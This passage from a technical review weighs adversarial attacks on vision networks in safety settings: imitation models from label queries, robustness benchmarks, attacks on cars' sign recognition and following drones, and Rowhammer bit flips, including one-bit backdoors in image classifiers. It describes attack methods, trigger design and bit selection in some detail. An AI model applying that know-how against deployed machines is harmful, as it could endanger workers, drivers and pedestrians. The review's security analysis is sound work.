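The formula assumes independent tries, so 1,000 frames of a worker standing still count as little more than one try. An attacker needs to vary clothes, posture and lighting. But the lasting causes of error that undermined the three-frame rule help an attacker, because they can be used again. Once a coat has worked, the chance that it will work again may be far above 0.1%. In the paper, which he co-wrote, Ian Goodfellow argues that the volume of errors usually matters less for security than whether they are easy to find,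 repeatable and shared between models.

In a working robot cell, every failed attempt stops the arm, and hundreds of unexplained stops would alert the staff. The attacker therefore needs to practise elsewhere, which is possible if they can buy or borrow a device that runs the same network, feed it images freely and observe its answers. Mass-produced devices often allow this, because all units of a product usually ship with the same weights. A supplier who retrains the network for each site makes practice on a bought copy less useful.

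Huckelberry and colleagues tested this kind of preparation on microcontroller networks. They assume that an attacker has temporary access to a device, can replace the camera signal with chosen images and sees only the final label, for instance through a pin that switches on when the device detects a person. They sent in 50,000 images, recorded the label for each and trained an imitation of the network on these pairs. They estimate that the querying takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip and the task. The imitation agreed with the original on about five images out of six. The attacker can then use the imitation to compute altered images, with no limit on tries, and use them against the real device.

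The attacker had an advantage in this experiment because the 50,000 images came from the same dataset used to train the target. Someone attacking a product with private training data would have to collect similar pictures, and the imitation might be worse.

### What eight-bit arithmetic changes

Rounding to eight bits makes a network's output change in steps instead of smoothly. Within a step, a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the output, so an attack that works by measuring slopes has no slope to follow. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tried ten attacks on 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three microcontroller networks, which recognised everyday objects, people and coffee-plant diseases. Quantization damped small alterations but could amplify larger ones, and images were farther from the decision boundary on average in the quantized networks. Altered images computed on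 the 32-bit versions transferred poorly to the quantized ones.

The table shows accuracy under attack. The last row comes from Huckelberry and colleagues, who also compiled the other figures from Costa and Pinto. Without an attack, accuracy was between 84.8% and 91.3%.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Objects, 32-bit | Objects, 8-bit | People, 32-bit | People, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
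| ZOO (estimates slopes from small test changes) | Class scores | 24.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% | 84.0% |
| Square (tries random square patches, small changes) | Class scores | 6.1% | 82.3% | 37.6% | 86.0% |
| Boundary (starts with a large change and shrinks it) | Label only | 7.7% | 6.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Projected gradient descent on an imitation | Label only | 40.2% | 38.0% | 74.4% | 75.7% |

For the object classifier, quantization is a weaker defence than the first two rows suggest. The Boundary attack reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 6.5% by finding errors that the other attacks had missed. It needs thousands of queries for each image, though, and it made larger changes to the 8-bit model's inputs, up to about 20 steps out of 255, compared with 8 for the imitation attack. The last row contradicts the earlier finding about transfer, since altered images made on an unquantized imitation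 worked about equally well against both versions.

In Huckelberry and colleagues' figures, their attack does similar damage at both precisions, and it compares well at eight bits because some competing attacks do badly there. These results don't support their broader claim that the attack's effectiveness is specific to quantized hardware.

The person detector held up better. The most damaging attack that used only labels, a one-step method related to projected gradient descent, reduced its accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a network with only two classes has a simpler boundary and no neighbouring third class that an altered image could be mistaken for. A version of the Square attack reduced accuracy to 64.6%, but it needed the class scores and changed some pixel values by about 80 steps, which is easy to see. All these figures are averages over pictures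 with and without people, so we can't tell from them how many people the detector missed. An attacker who wants to enter a robot cell unnoticed needs only one alteration that reliably hides a person.

### How robust the best networks are now

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for the worst change within a fixed limit. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this is an upper bound, because a better attack might find errors that current ones missed. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in their study had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy.

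The most effective widely used defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defended networks with a fixed set of four attacks. The most robust model for each of three tasks had these scores:

| Task | Largest change per pixel value | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
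|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

This is real progress from zero, but an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model fail on about one image in four. The newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024, so unlisted methods may do better than these figures.

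Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Where Bunzel could compare defended and undefended models of exactly the same design, the defended ones were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the task. In a safety function, those extra mistakes use up part of the failure budget even if no attacker ever appears, and they also make the test set attack easier.

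Model size is another obstacle for small devices. The leading models in the table have roughly 200 million weights or more. Even at eight bits per weight, they would need about a hundred times the 2 MB of weight storage on the low-power microcontroller described earlier. Costa and Pinto found that adversarial training and similar methods carry over to small quantized networks, since these methods add no computation when the device runs. But a small network can't be expected to match the large models' scores.

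### From an existing error to a usable one

The geometry shows that errors exist near most images. To use one, an attacker has to find an input that causes it and deliver that input to the network.

An attacker can usually find an error that is close enough by using projected gradient descent. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, but this offers little protection because the attacker doesn't need the nearest one.

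Getting the error to the network is harder. Changing each of 3,072 values by one step out of 255 requires control over every pixel. Someone standing in a factory can control cloth, paint and lighting, but the lens, viewing angle and camera noise all alter the picture before it reaches the network. Huckelberry and colleagues mention stickers and printed clothing as threats, but their experiments sent digital images straight into the device. An attacker who could do that in a robot cell could instead send a picture of an empty floor, which the network would classify correctly while the arm kept moving.

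Gilmer and colleagues made a broader version of this objection in their paper on the rules of the game. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that people couldn't see, and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, without knowing anything about machine learning. In the robot cell, a worker could hide behind a stack of boxes or cover the lens.

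That objection makes the geometric results less relevant to the robot cell, but it doesn't make the cell safer. An attacker who doesn't need to be subtle can use far more inputs than the tests of small changes cover, so a robust accuracy of 75% for changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 doesn't guarantee protection against a large printed pattern or an unusual coat. How often such an object would work depends on the camera, the scene and the rest of the machine, as attacks on real traffic-sign systems illustrate.

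## Third view: only an error that changes what the system does counts

A self-driving car can misread a road sign and still drive correctly, for instance because it detected the sign a second earlier. Researchers who take the third view therefore judge an attack by what the whole vehicle or machine does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines a system-level failure as behaviour that violates the system's functional or safety requirements.

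In this view, a wrong label can hurt people only if it makes the machine move wrongly, and several stages of software lie between the label and the motor. Detectors make mistakes constantly even when nobody is attacking them, so engineers design the later stages to cope with errors. Most papers report only the attack success rate measured on the model, which doesn't account for those stages. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues surveyed attacks that researchers had judged by their effect on the vehicle, and narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers.

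### From a label to the brakes

In a typical self-driving car, a detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker links them from frame to frame, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller operates the steering and brakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains how the tracker filters out errors. The tracker adds an object to its list only after the detector has reported it in H consecutive frames, and deletes it only after R frames without a matching detection. At 30 frames per second, a common recommendation is H = 6 and R = 60. A false detection must therefore last 0.2 seconds to have any effect, and a real object stays on the list for two seconds after the detector loses it.

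This is the three-frame rule from the robot cell on a larger scale. To remove a stop sign from the tracker's list, an attack has to make the detector miss the sign in 60 frames in a row. If the frames were independent, an attack that works in 90% of frames would succeed with probability 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. Even at 98% per frame, the probability would be only 30%.

A car must also start braking early enough to stop at the sign. A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Braking hard at 6 m/s², it needs about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 35 mph and the detector loses the sign 40 metres away, after the tracker has listed it. The car reaches the 20-metre point 1.3 seconds later, while the sign is still on the tracker's list, and starts to brake.

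Other errors have little effect because they concern objects that are not in the car's way. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) attacked two detectors that locate objects with a pair of cameras, then fed the detectors' output to a motion planner. The attacks often produced ghost objects at the roadside, which greatly reduced the detectors' precision but hardly affected the driving. A small drop in precision also did not guarantee a small risk.

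### Stop signs that cars obeyed anyway

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence for the third view in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs with the most effective published attack patterns, filmed them outdoors from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often a detector missed each sign at each distance. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The simulated car also used a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

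The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over all distances. But none of the attacks made the car run the stop sign in ten trials each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The tracker had always listed the sign before the car reached its braking point.

The detection rates at each distance help explain how an attack with a 71% success rate can achieve nothing. The 71% is an average over nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the attack succeeded 99.9% or 100% of the time, but the detector, an older model called YOLO v2, didn't detect an unaltered sign at those distances either. Between 5 and 20 metres, where hiding the sign could have made a difference, the attack succeeded only 33.1% of the time.

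Wang and colleagues then used their analysis to improve the attacks. An attacker develops an adversarial pattern by pasting it into many pictures at different sizes and adjusting it until the detector fails. Earlier attackers had picked the sizes evenly from an arbitrary range. But a sign's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed records many frames of a small sign and few of a large one, with the number of frames at size s proportional to 1/s². The redesigned attacks used sizes in these proportions, and only those the sign has between the point where the detector can first pick it up and the point where the car has to brake.

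| Detector under attack | Sign hidden in the critical range, original attack | Sign hidden in the critical range, redesigned attack | Runs in which the car ran the sign, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33.1% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 33.8% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 26.6% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The table leaves out speeds at which the simulated car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign. Across the six remaining combinations, violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs. (The 10% figure needed a further adjustment to the pattern.) The improvement looks much smaller at the component level. Against YOLO v2, the attack went from hiding the sign in 71.2% of all frames to hiding it in 87.8%, while violations at 25 mph went from none to all ten runs.

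Even the original attacks caused failures under some conditions. A car travelling at 35 mph that brakes gently, at 3.4 m/s², has to start braking about 36 metres before the sign, where the attacks hide the sign better. With gentle braking, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An older attack that hides pedestrians with a printed T-shirt made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs before it was redesigned and 82% afterwards.

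The simulation may also have understated the effect of the attacks, because it deleted detections at random, frame by frame, while real misses tend to last for many frames in a row.

### Tests on four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they developed the patterns on two public detectors and tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, making five functions in total. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations. For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on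 the roof of a car park and watched whether it appeared on the car's display.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the correct sign every time. The other two combinations were attacks on one car's stop-sign function, and both succeeded in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on detectors other than the one used to develop the pattern. But one of the two attacks that always worked had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper. The published rates did not reliably predict which attacks would work on a real car.

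Three passes can't rule out an attack that works occasionally. If a pattern hid the sign on one pass in three, it would still fail on all three passes about 30% of the time. The experiment also measured what the display showed the driver, and a car that displays the wrong sign does not necessarily brake or accelerate because of it.

### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They held up a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. All three cars still treated the sign as present. A tracker usually keeps an object for no more than three seconds, but these cars stored the sign with its position and cleared it only after passing that position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

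The memory affects hiding and faking in opposite ways. Suppose that on its approach a car has n separate moments at which it could detect and store a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single correct detection puts the sign into memory:

P(hide) = pⁿ

To fake a sign, the attack has to succeed only once, so the earlier formula for repeated tries applies:

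P(fake) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and ten moments, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds 0.1% of the time and an attempt to fake one succeeds 99.9% of the time.

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign, 10 moments | Faking a sign, 10 moments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

The same memory therefore absorbs one kind of error and amplifies the other. The robot cell has a similar asymmetry if the controller stops the arm whenever the detector reports a person in any frame. Someone who wants to enter unnoticed has to fool the detector in every frame, while someone who wants to halt production only has to make it report a person falsely once.

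Wang and colleagues used these formulas, with p varying by distance, to re-evaluate published attacks. One hiding attack's success rate fell from an average of 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the whole approach, and another's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. A faking attack from the same paper as the second hiding attack had looked much weaker frame by frame, but its success rate for the whole approach was 87.6%.

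The formulas assume independence, as did the three-frame rule, which made that rule too optimistic. If a pattern that works at 30 metres usually works at 20 metres as well, hiding is easier than the formula predicts and faking is harder. In the extreme case, where the attack works either at every moment or at none, hiding and faking both succeed with probability p.

The formulas also suggest that the low speed in the car-park test made the attack less likely to succeed. If a sign is detectable from 30 metres and each moment lasts a second, a car at 5 mph has about 13 chances to store it, and a car at 30 mph has about two. An attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment would hide the sign on 25% of approaches at the lower speed and 81% at the higher one.

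Memory also cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted every pattern, and the only function that any attack fooled was in a car with memory. The patterns may not have worked on most of the cars' detectors.

### When the system amplifies an error

Recent attacks with fake signs have been more successful on real cars, as we would expect from the calculation. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to create patterns that look like logos or street art to people but are classified as traffic signs by detectors. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought they saw a real sign. Two commercial cars displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit or a false children-crossing warning on 97% of passes.

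In a simulated car that braked in response to signs, the new pattern caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while older fake signs caused none. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to range, because the car recognised the older patterns only when it was too close for them to affect its decision. A car that remembers signs may display a fake one after detecting it once, but in other systems the error must last to have an effect.

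Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found the same in a driving simulator. They put a pattern that imitates a stop sign on pedestrians' T-shirts. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, and neither did two who stood still, each wearing half of the pattern, although the driving software reported stop signs about three times as often as pedestrians. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five runs out of ten. But it also stopped in three runs with an ordinary red flower on the shirts and in one with plain shirts, so ten runs are too few to tell how much the attack pattern contributed.

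An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues made a detector report a car slightly to one side of where it was. The tracker matched the shifted box to the same car and calculated a false sideways speed from it. Once the detections returned to normal, the real car no longer matched its predicted position, so the tracker followed a car that wasn't there for up to two seconds and did not track the real one for 0.2 seconds. On recorded video, this attack succeeded almost every time if it controlled three consecutive frames, while attacks that only removed the car from the detector's output succeeded at most 25% of the time.

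Drones show amplification most clearly because their control loop turns a wrong measurement directly into movement. A drone that follows a person keeps its distance by keeping the box around that person the same size in the picture. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone flies forward until it has halved the distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the tracking network lock onto a small part of it. With an ordinary attack pattern, the drone comes closer and then settles at a new distance, but theirs is designed to keep the box shrinking as the drone approaches, so that the drone keeps flying forward.

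Xie and colleagues tested patterned umbrellas on three consumer drones, with ten flights each and no access to the drones' software. One pattern worked on all three. It drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights, but never made it crash. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about two metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. The researchers suspect that the larger drone checks whether its tracking result is plausible and the lighter ones don't. If so, whether a wrong bounding box leads to a crash depends on that check.

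In some newer cars, one network turns camera images directly into a planned path, leaving fewer separate stages that could absorb an error. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports collision rates of up to 38.4% for such planners when the attacker could change the pixels of each frame, and 13.6% with a single fixed, printable patch. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% against three driving models that also process language, but these rates measure the actions the models recommended, not what a car then did.

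### What a failed attack can prove

The main objection to the third view is that a failed attack is weak evidence about attacks nobody has tried. In the stop-sign study, the researchers found that existing attacks had no effect, then found a way to make an attack work in the same paper. They had full access to the detector, but all they needed to know about the rest of the car was its braking distance and the range at which the detector picks up a sign. An attacker could estimate both by testing a similar car.

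Supporters of the third view can reply that this confirms their method. The redesigned attack is dangerous because it made the simulated car run the stop sign, which the attack's designers achieved by studying the system. A higher success rate on the model would not have been enough, since the fake signs that the simulated car recognised too late had no effect on its driving. This is a convincing defence of system-level measurement, but it doesn't justify treating a machine as secure because it withstood attacks designed without knowledge of how it works.

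To settle the dispute, attackers who know the whole pipeline would have to test complete products. No existing experiment fully does this. The redesigned stop-sign attack accounted for tracking and braking, but the car was simulated. The commercial cars were real, but the attacks on them came before the discovery that these cars remember signs. The drone experiments came closest because real products moved in response, although the attackers had developed the umbrella on a public tracking network. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the original stop-sign result as a reason to test on real hardware in a closed loop. *AD²* (2026) explains that in a closed loop, each decision immediately affects what happens next.

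Such tests would also need normal driving speeds and many more runs. If an attack fails three times out of three, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. After 30 failures in 30 runs, that upper limit falls to about 10%. If attackers who knew the braking distance and the tracker's settings still failed that consistently, a designer could reasonably discount the detector errors they had exploited, at least for that product and those attackers. If they usually succeeded, the second view would be closer to the truth.

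## Do a few chosen bit flips defeat the statistical argument?

The attacks in the previous two sections changed the camera's input. An attacker can also change the network itself, because its weights and biases are numbers stored in a memory chip. In a bit-flip attack, the attacker changes a few of the stored bits to alter the network's answers.

The soft-error studies seem to support the budget view because they found that most random flips do no harm. However, they averaged over all the bits, and an attacker can look for the most damaging ones. The risk from an attack therefore depends on how much damage a few well-chosen flips can do and who can cause them.

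### What one flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has the value

v = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + m)

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent (from 0 to 255) and m is the fraction. The number 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. A flip in the top exponent bit raises e to 254, which is how 0.5 turns into 2¹²⁷, the 1.7 × 10³⁸ mentioned earlier. Every weight smaller than 2 has a 0 in that position, so almost every weight in a floating-point network is one flip away from an absurd value.

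An 8-bit weight has no exponent. Its bits stand for fixed amounts:

q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀

The limit of 128 steps per flip comes from the sign bit, b₇. Flipping bit k of a 32-bit integer bias likewise changes the stored integer by 2ᵏ and the real value by 2ᵏ times the scale factor. The table uses the scales of the toy neuron from the first section, 0.005 for weights and 0.0001 for the bias.

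| Stored number | Flipped bit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float weight | Top fraction bit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 32-bit float weight | Sign | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 32-bit float weight | Top exponent bit | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit weight | Lowest bit | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| 8-bit weight | Sign | 0.2 | −0.44 |
| 32-bit bias | Bit 10 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 32-bit bias | Bit 20 | 0.5 | 105.4 |

The sign flip in the 8-bit weight lowers the neuron's total from 4100 to −2300, so after ReLU the neuron outputs 0 instead of 8. That is a large change for one neuron, but its size depends on the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is 0, the flip has no effect, and even the largest possible input changes the total by only 128 × 128, or 16,384 steps.

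Flipping one bit of the bias can change the total by up to two billion steps, whatever the input. In the toy neuron, the next layer accepts values up to 6.35. Flipping any one of bits 16 to 30 of the bias raises the neuron's output to that maximum, and flipping the sign bit drops it to zero. A single flip in any of these 16 bits, half of the bias's 32, therefore forces the output to one end of its range.

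### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) tried to find how few bit flips would ruin a quantized network. They considered floating-point networks too easy a target, because flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to make ResNet-18, a common image classifier, malfunction.

Their search works much like the gradient attacks on images. The attacker runs a few hundred pictures through the network and calculates how steeply the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, would rise if each stored bit changed. In every layer, the search flips the most promising bit, measures the loss and restores the bit. It then keeps only the flip that raised the loss most and repeats the process on the altered network. The attacker needs the exact weights but no training data or correct labels, since the network's original answers can serve as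 the reference.

At eight bits per weight, ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 of them at random, the network lost 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet. When they flipped 13 chosen bits, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. Only 11 chosen flips had a similar effect on the larger ResNet-50. Storing the weights in six or four bits gave no clear protection.

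This contrast is consistent with the soft-error studies. At the memory fault rate that Li, Hari and colleagues used in 2017, a bit would flip somewhere in ResNet-18's weights about once in 60 years. The chance of 13 or more flips anywhere in the weights within ten years is about 1 in 10²⁰. A designer can safely ignore the possibility of that happening by accident. But the calculation assumes that flips occur independently and at natural rates, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

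The flips in the 2019 study were simulated. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used Rowhammer to flip bits on real computers. Within minutes, they reduced 12 quantized image and speech networks to guessing with 2 to 24 flips.

Their results also show that such an attack has to be precise. A single flip in a quantized weight had no visible effect on accuracy 99% of the time, and accidental extra flips could even reduce the damage. The search therefore had to consider which memory cells would flip on the target machine. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, which is realistic for the many products that use a public model. The damage is usually temporary, because the computer loads a clean copy of the weights when it restarts.

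Later attackers have needed less information. For example, *No Data, No Optimization* (2025) reports severe disruption from flipping one to ten sign bits, chosen without any test images or search.

### Backdoors that need only one flip

A network that has lost all its accuracy is easy to notice. In the robot cell, a detector with random outputs would soon stop the arm for no reason, and a test with a few known pictures would reveal the fault. A backdoor is more useful to someone who wants to enter the cell unseen, because the detector works normally until the trigger appears.

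Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted backdoors in floating-point networks by flipping a single bit. Their attack, ONEFLIP, changes a weight in the last layer, which computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, called features. The attacker chooses a weight that connects one feature to the desired class. Flipping the weight's top exponent bit would wreck the network, and flipping a fraction bit would change the weight too little, so the attacker looks for a weight with exactly one 0 among its lower seven exponent bits and flips that bit. This sets the exponent to 127, which always puts the new weight between 1 and 2.

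The attacker also computes a trigger, a faint pattern that makes the chosen feature unusually large. Suppose the detector in the robot cell runs in floating point, and a feature feeds the "vehicle" logit through a weight of 0.08. The flip turns this weight into 1.28. The feature has a value of 0.1 on an ordinary frame and 10 on a frame with the trigger. If the trigger affects nothing else, a worker in plain view produces these logits:

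| Frame | Weight | Person | Vehicle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 9.0 | 3.80 | Person |
| Ordinary | 1.28 | 9.0 | 3.92 | Person |
| With trigger | 0.08 | 9.0 | 4.59 | Person |
| With trigger | 1.28 | 9.0 | 16.59 | Vehicle |

Neither the flip nor the trigger alone changes the answer. On ordinary frames, the flip adds 0.12 to the vehicle logit, which can matter only for the few frames with a margin below that.

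ONEFLIP made networks assign the attacker's class to 99.6% of images with the trigger, averaged over tests on everyday objects, traffic signs and ImageNet. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by an average of 0.06%, or about six more mistakes in a test of 10,000 images. For a network with 95% accuracy, the result of a test that size already varies by about 0.2 percentage points depending on which images are used, so an engineer who checks the device with fresh images has almost no chance of noticing the backdoor.

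Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, extended the idea to quantized networks. Their attack, SOLEFLIP, had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%. They also tried a standard detection tool that reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for one that stands out. According to the paper's supplement, the reconstructed trigger for the attacker's class looked no different from the others.

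These success rates are for the model alone. To attack a whole machine in a factory, an attacker would still need a trigger that works after passing through the camera lens and any tracker, and most of the stop-sign attacks failed for that reason.

In practice, an attacker may also be unable to flip exactly the bits they choose. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that only a tiny share of DRAM cells can flip, in a pattern unique to each chip, and that Rowhammer also flips neighbouring bits that the attacker didn't want to change. A backdoor that works on one chip may therefore fail on another. Their method first maps which bits can be flipped on a particular chip, then builds the backdoor from those. It reached a success rate of close to 90% on three memory chips, with accuracy on ordinary inputs above 83%.

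That accuracy is lower than the 92% that ResNet-20, one of the two networks tested, scored at eight bits in the 2019 study. The two versions may have been trained differently, but the gap suggests that a backdoor made from real memory faults can lower accuracy by several percentage points, which a routine accuracy test would detect.

### How well eight-bit weights survive

The 128-step limit should make a quantized network harder to disrupt. Breier and colleagues tested this with four image classifiers in four number formats. They copied each network's weights into a 4 MB memory chip, one segment at a time, and hit the chip with a single magnetic pulse. Then they read the weights back and ran the network on a separate graphics card, so that only damaged weights could affect the result.

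The pulse corrupted 6% to 8% of the bits, with little difference between formats. But the accuracy of floating-point networks almost always fell to the level of guessing. In the 32-bit versions, about 1.3% of the weights in a segment turned into "not a number", a special code that makes every sum containing it invalid. Other weights grew to around 10³⁸.

The 8-bit networks did better, although the result depended heavily on which part of the network the pulse damaged:

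| 8-bit network | Undamaged accuracy | First segment damaged | Middle segment damaged | Last segment damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |

Breier and colleagues emphasise that VGG-11 kept an accuracy of about 70% after one pulse flipped some 2.5 million bits, but this happened only when the pulse hit the middle of the network. One layer there takes up 98 MB, so a 4 MB segment covers only 4% of it, and the pulse changed about 0.6% of the layer's weights. The early layers are much smaller, and every later layer depends on their output. Rakin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2019. In a similar network, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while 20 in the last layer left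 it at 84.6%.

Designers of small devices therefore have little reason to be reassured by VGG-11's resilience. It came from a huge layer with many surplus weights, and the whole network is over a hundred times too large for a microcontroller with 1 MB of memory. A network that fits on such a chip would occupy less than one of these segments, so a similar pulse would probably damage all of it, including the first layers.

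### The numbers that stay at 32 bits

Abumandour and colleagues studied where a bit flip does the most harm in a quantized network. They flipped one random bit at a time in each group of parameters and measured how much the logits moved. In six image and speech networks, the expected squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a typical group of biases as for a typical group of 8-bit weights, which means the logits moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far.

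The toy neuron shows why, since flipping one of the high bits in its bias holds its output at one end of its range for every input. In an image network, the same bias applies at every position in the picture, so one flip can blank out a channel, the map that one filter produces, and pass the error to the layers that follow. In ResNet-18, one random flip among the high-precision parameters typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while one among the 8-bit weights typically didn't lower it.

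This also explains why random flips look harmless in quantized networks. Biases hold few of the bits, so random flips rarely hit them. After 64 flips spread over all the parameters, typical accuracy had barely changed in five of the six networks. The exception was DS-CNN, a tiny network for spoken commands with about 22,600 parameters. Biases make up 9.7% of its bits, and 64 random flips reduced it to guessing in a third of the runs. So the budget view's argument that random faults mostly land somewhere harmless can be weaker for the smallest networks.

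Abumandour and colleagues used this to build CoarseHammer, an attack that targets the biases and can use a flip in any of their bits. The attacker has to know the network's architecture, which reveals where the biases are, but doesn't need to know any of the weights. When every flip landed on a bias, all six networks dropped to random guessing within 32 flips in about 90% or more of runs, and several typically needed only two to four flips. Retraining didn't reliably help, even while the device was in use, because it changes the values of the weights but leaves the biases stored at 32 bits.

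Accepting any bit makes the attack far less dependent on luck with the memory chip. Let p be the probability that a given memory cell can flip, m the number of memory pages the attacker can choose from, and L the number of acceptable bits on the target page. The chance that at least one page has a flippable cell in a useful place is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐᴸ

If only one memory cell in 100 million can flip, as on a very robust chip, an attacker who needs one exact bit (L = 1) has a 0.26% chance of finding a suitable page in one gigabyte of memory (262,144 pages). If any bit of 35 biases on the page will do, L is 1,120 and the chance rises to about 95%. As with repeated tries, each acceptable bit adds another chance of success.

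Abumandour and colleagues also carried out the attack on a desktop computer:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Accuracy before | Typical accuracy after | Average flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Spoken commands | 22,600 | 92.0% | 9.9% | 2.8 |
| ResNet8 | Everyday objects | 77,700 | 78.0% | 10.5% | 2.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | Person in the picture or not | 211,000 | 85.4% | 52.8% | 3.9 |
| ResNet18 | Everyday objects | 11.2 million | 95.9% | 9.3% | 11.7 |
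| ResNet50 | Everyday objects | 23.5 million | 96.1% | 21.6% | 9.7 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of about 10% for spoken commands, 11% for objects and 50% for people. The three smallest networks, which are the kind that runs on microcontrollers, needed the fewest bit flips.

The person detector matters most for the robot cell, but its accuracy alone doesn't show how dangerous the attack would be there. A detector stuck on "person" would stop the arm, which costs money, while one stuck on "no person" would let the arm run into a worker. Both would score about 50%, and an attacker using CoarseHammer can't control which one results.

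### How the two results fit together

The two teams damaged different numbers, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Breier and colleagues recommend 8-bit storage for its resistance to faults, but they describe their segments as parts of the network's weights, so the biases were probably never under the coil. Abumandour and colleagues made quantized networks fail with three flips by attacking only the biases.

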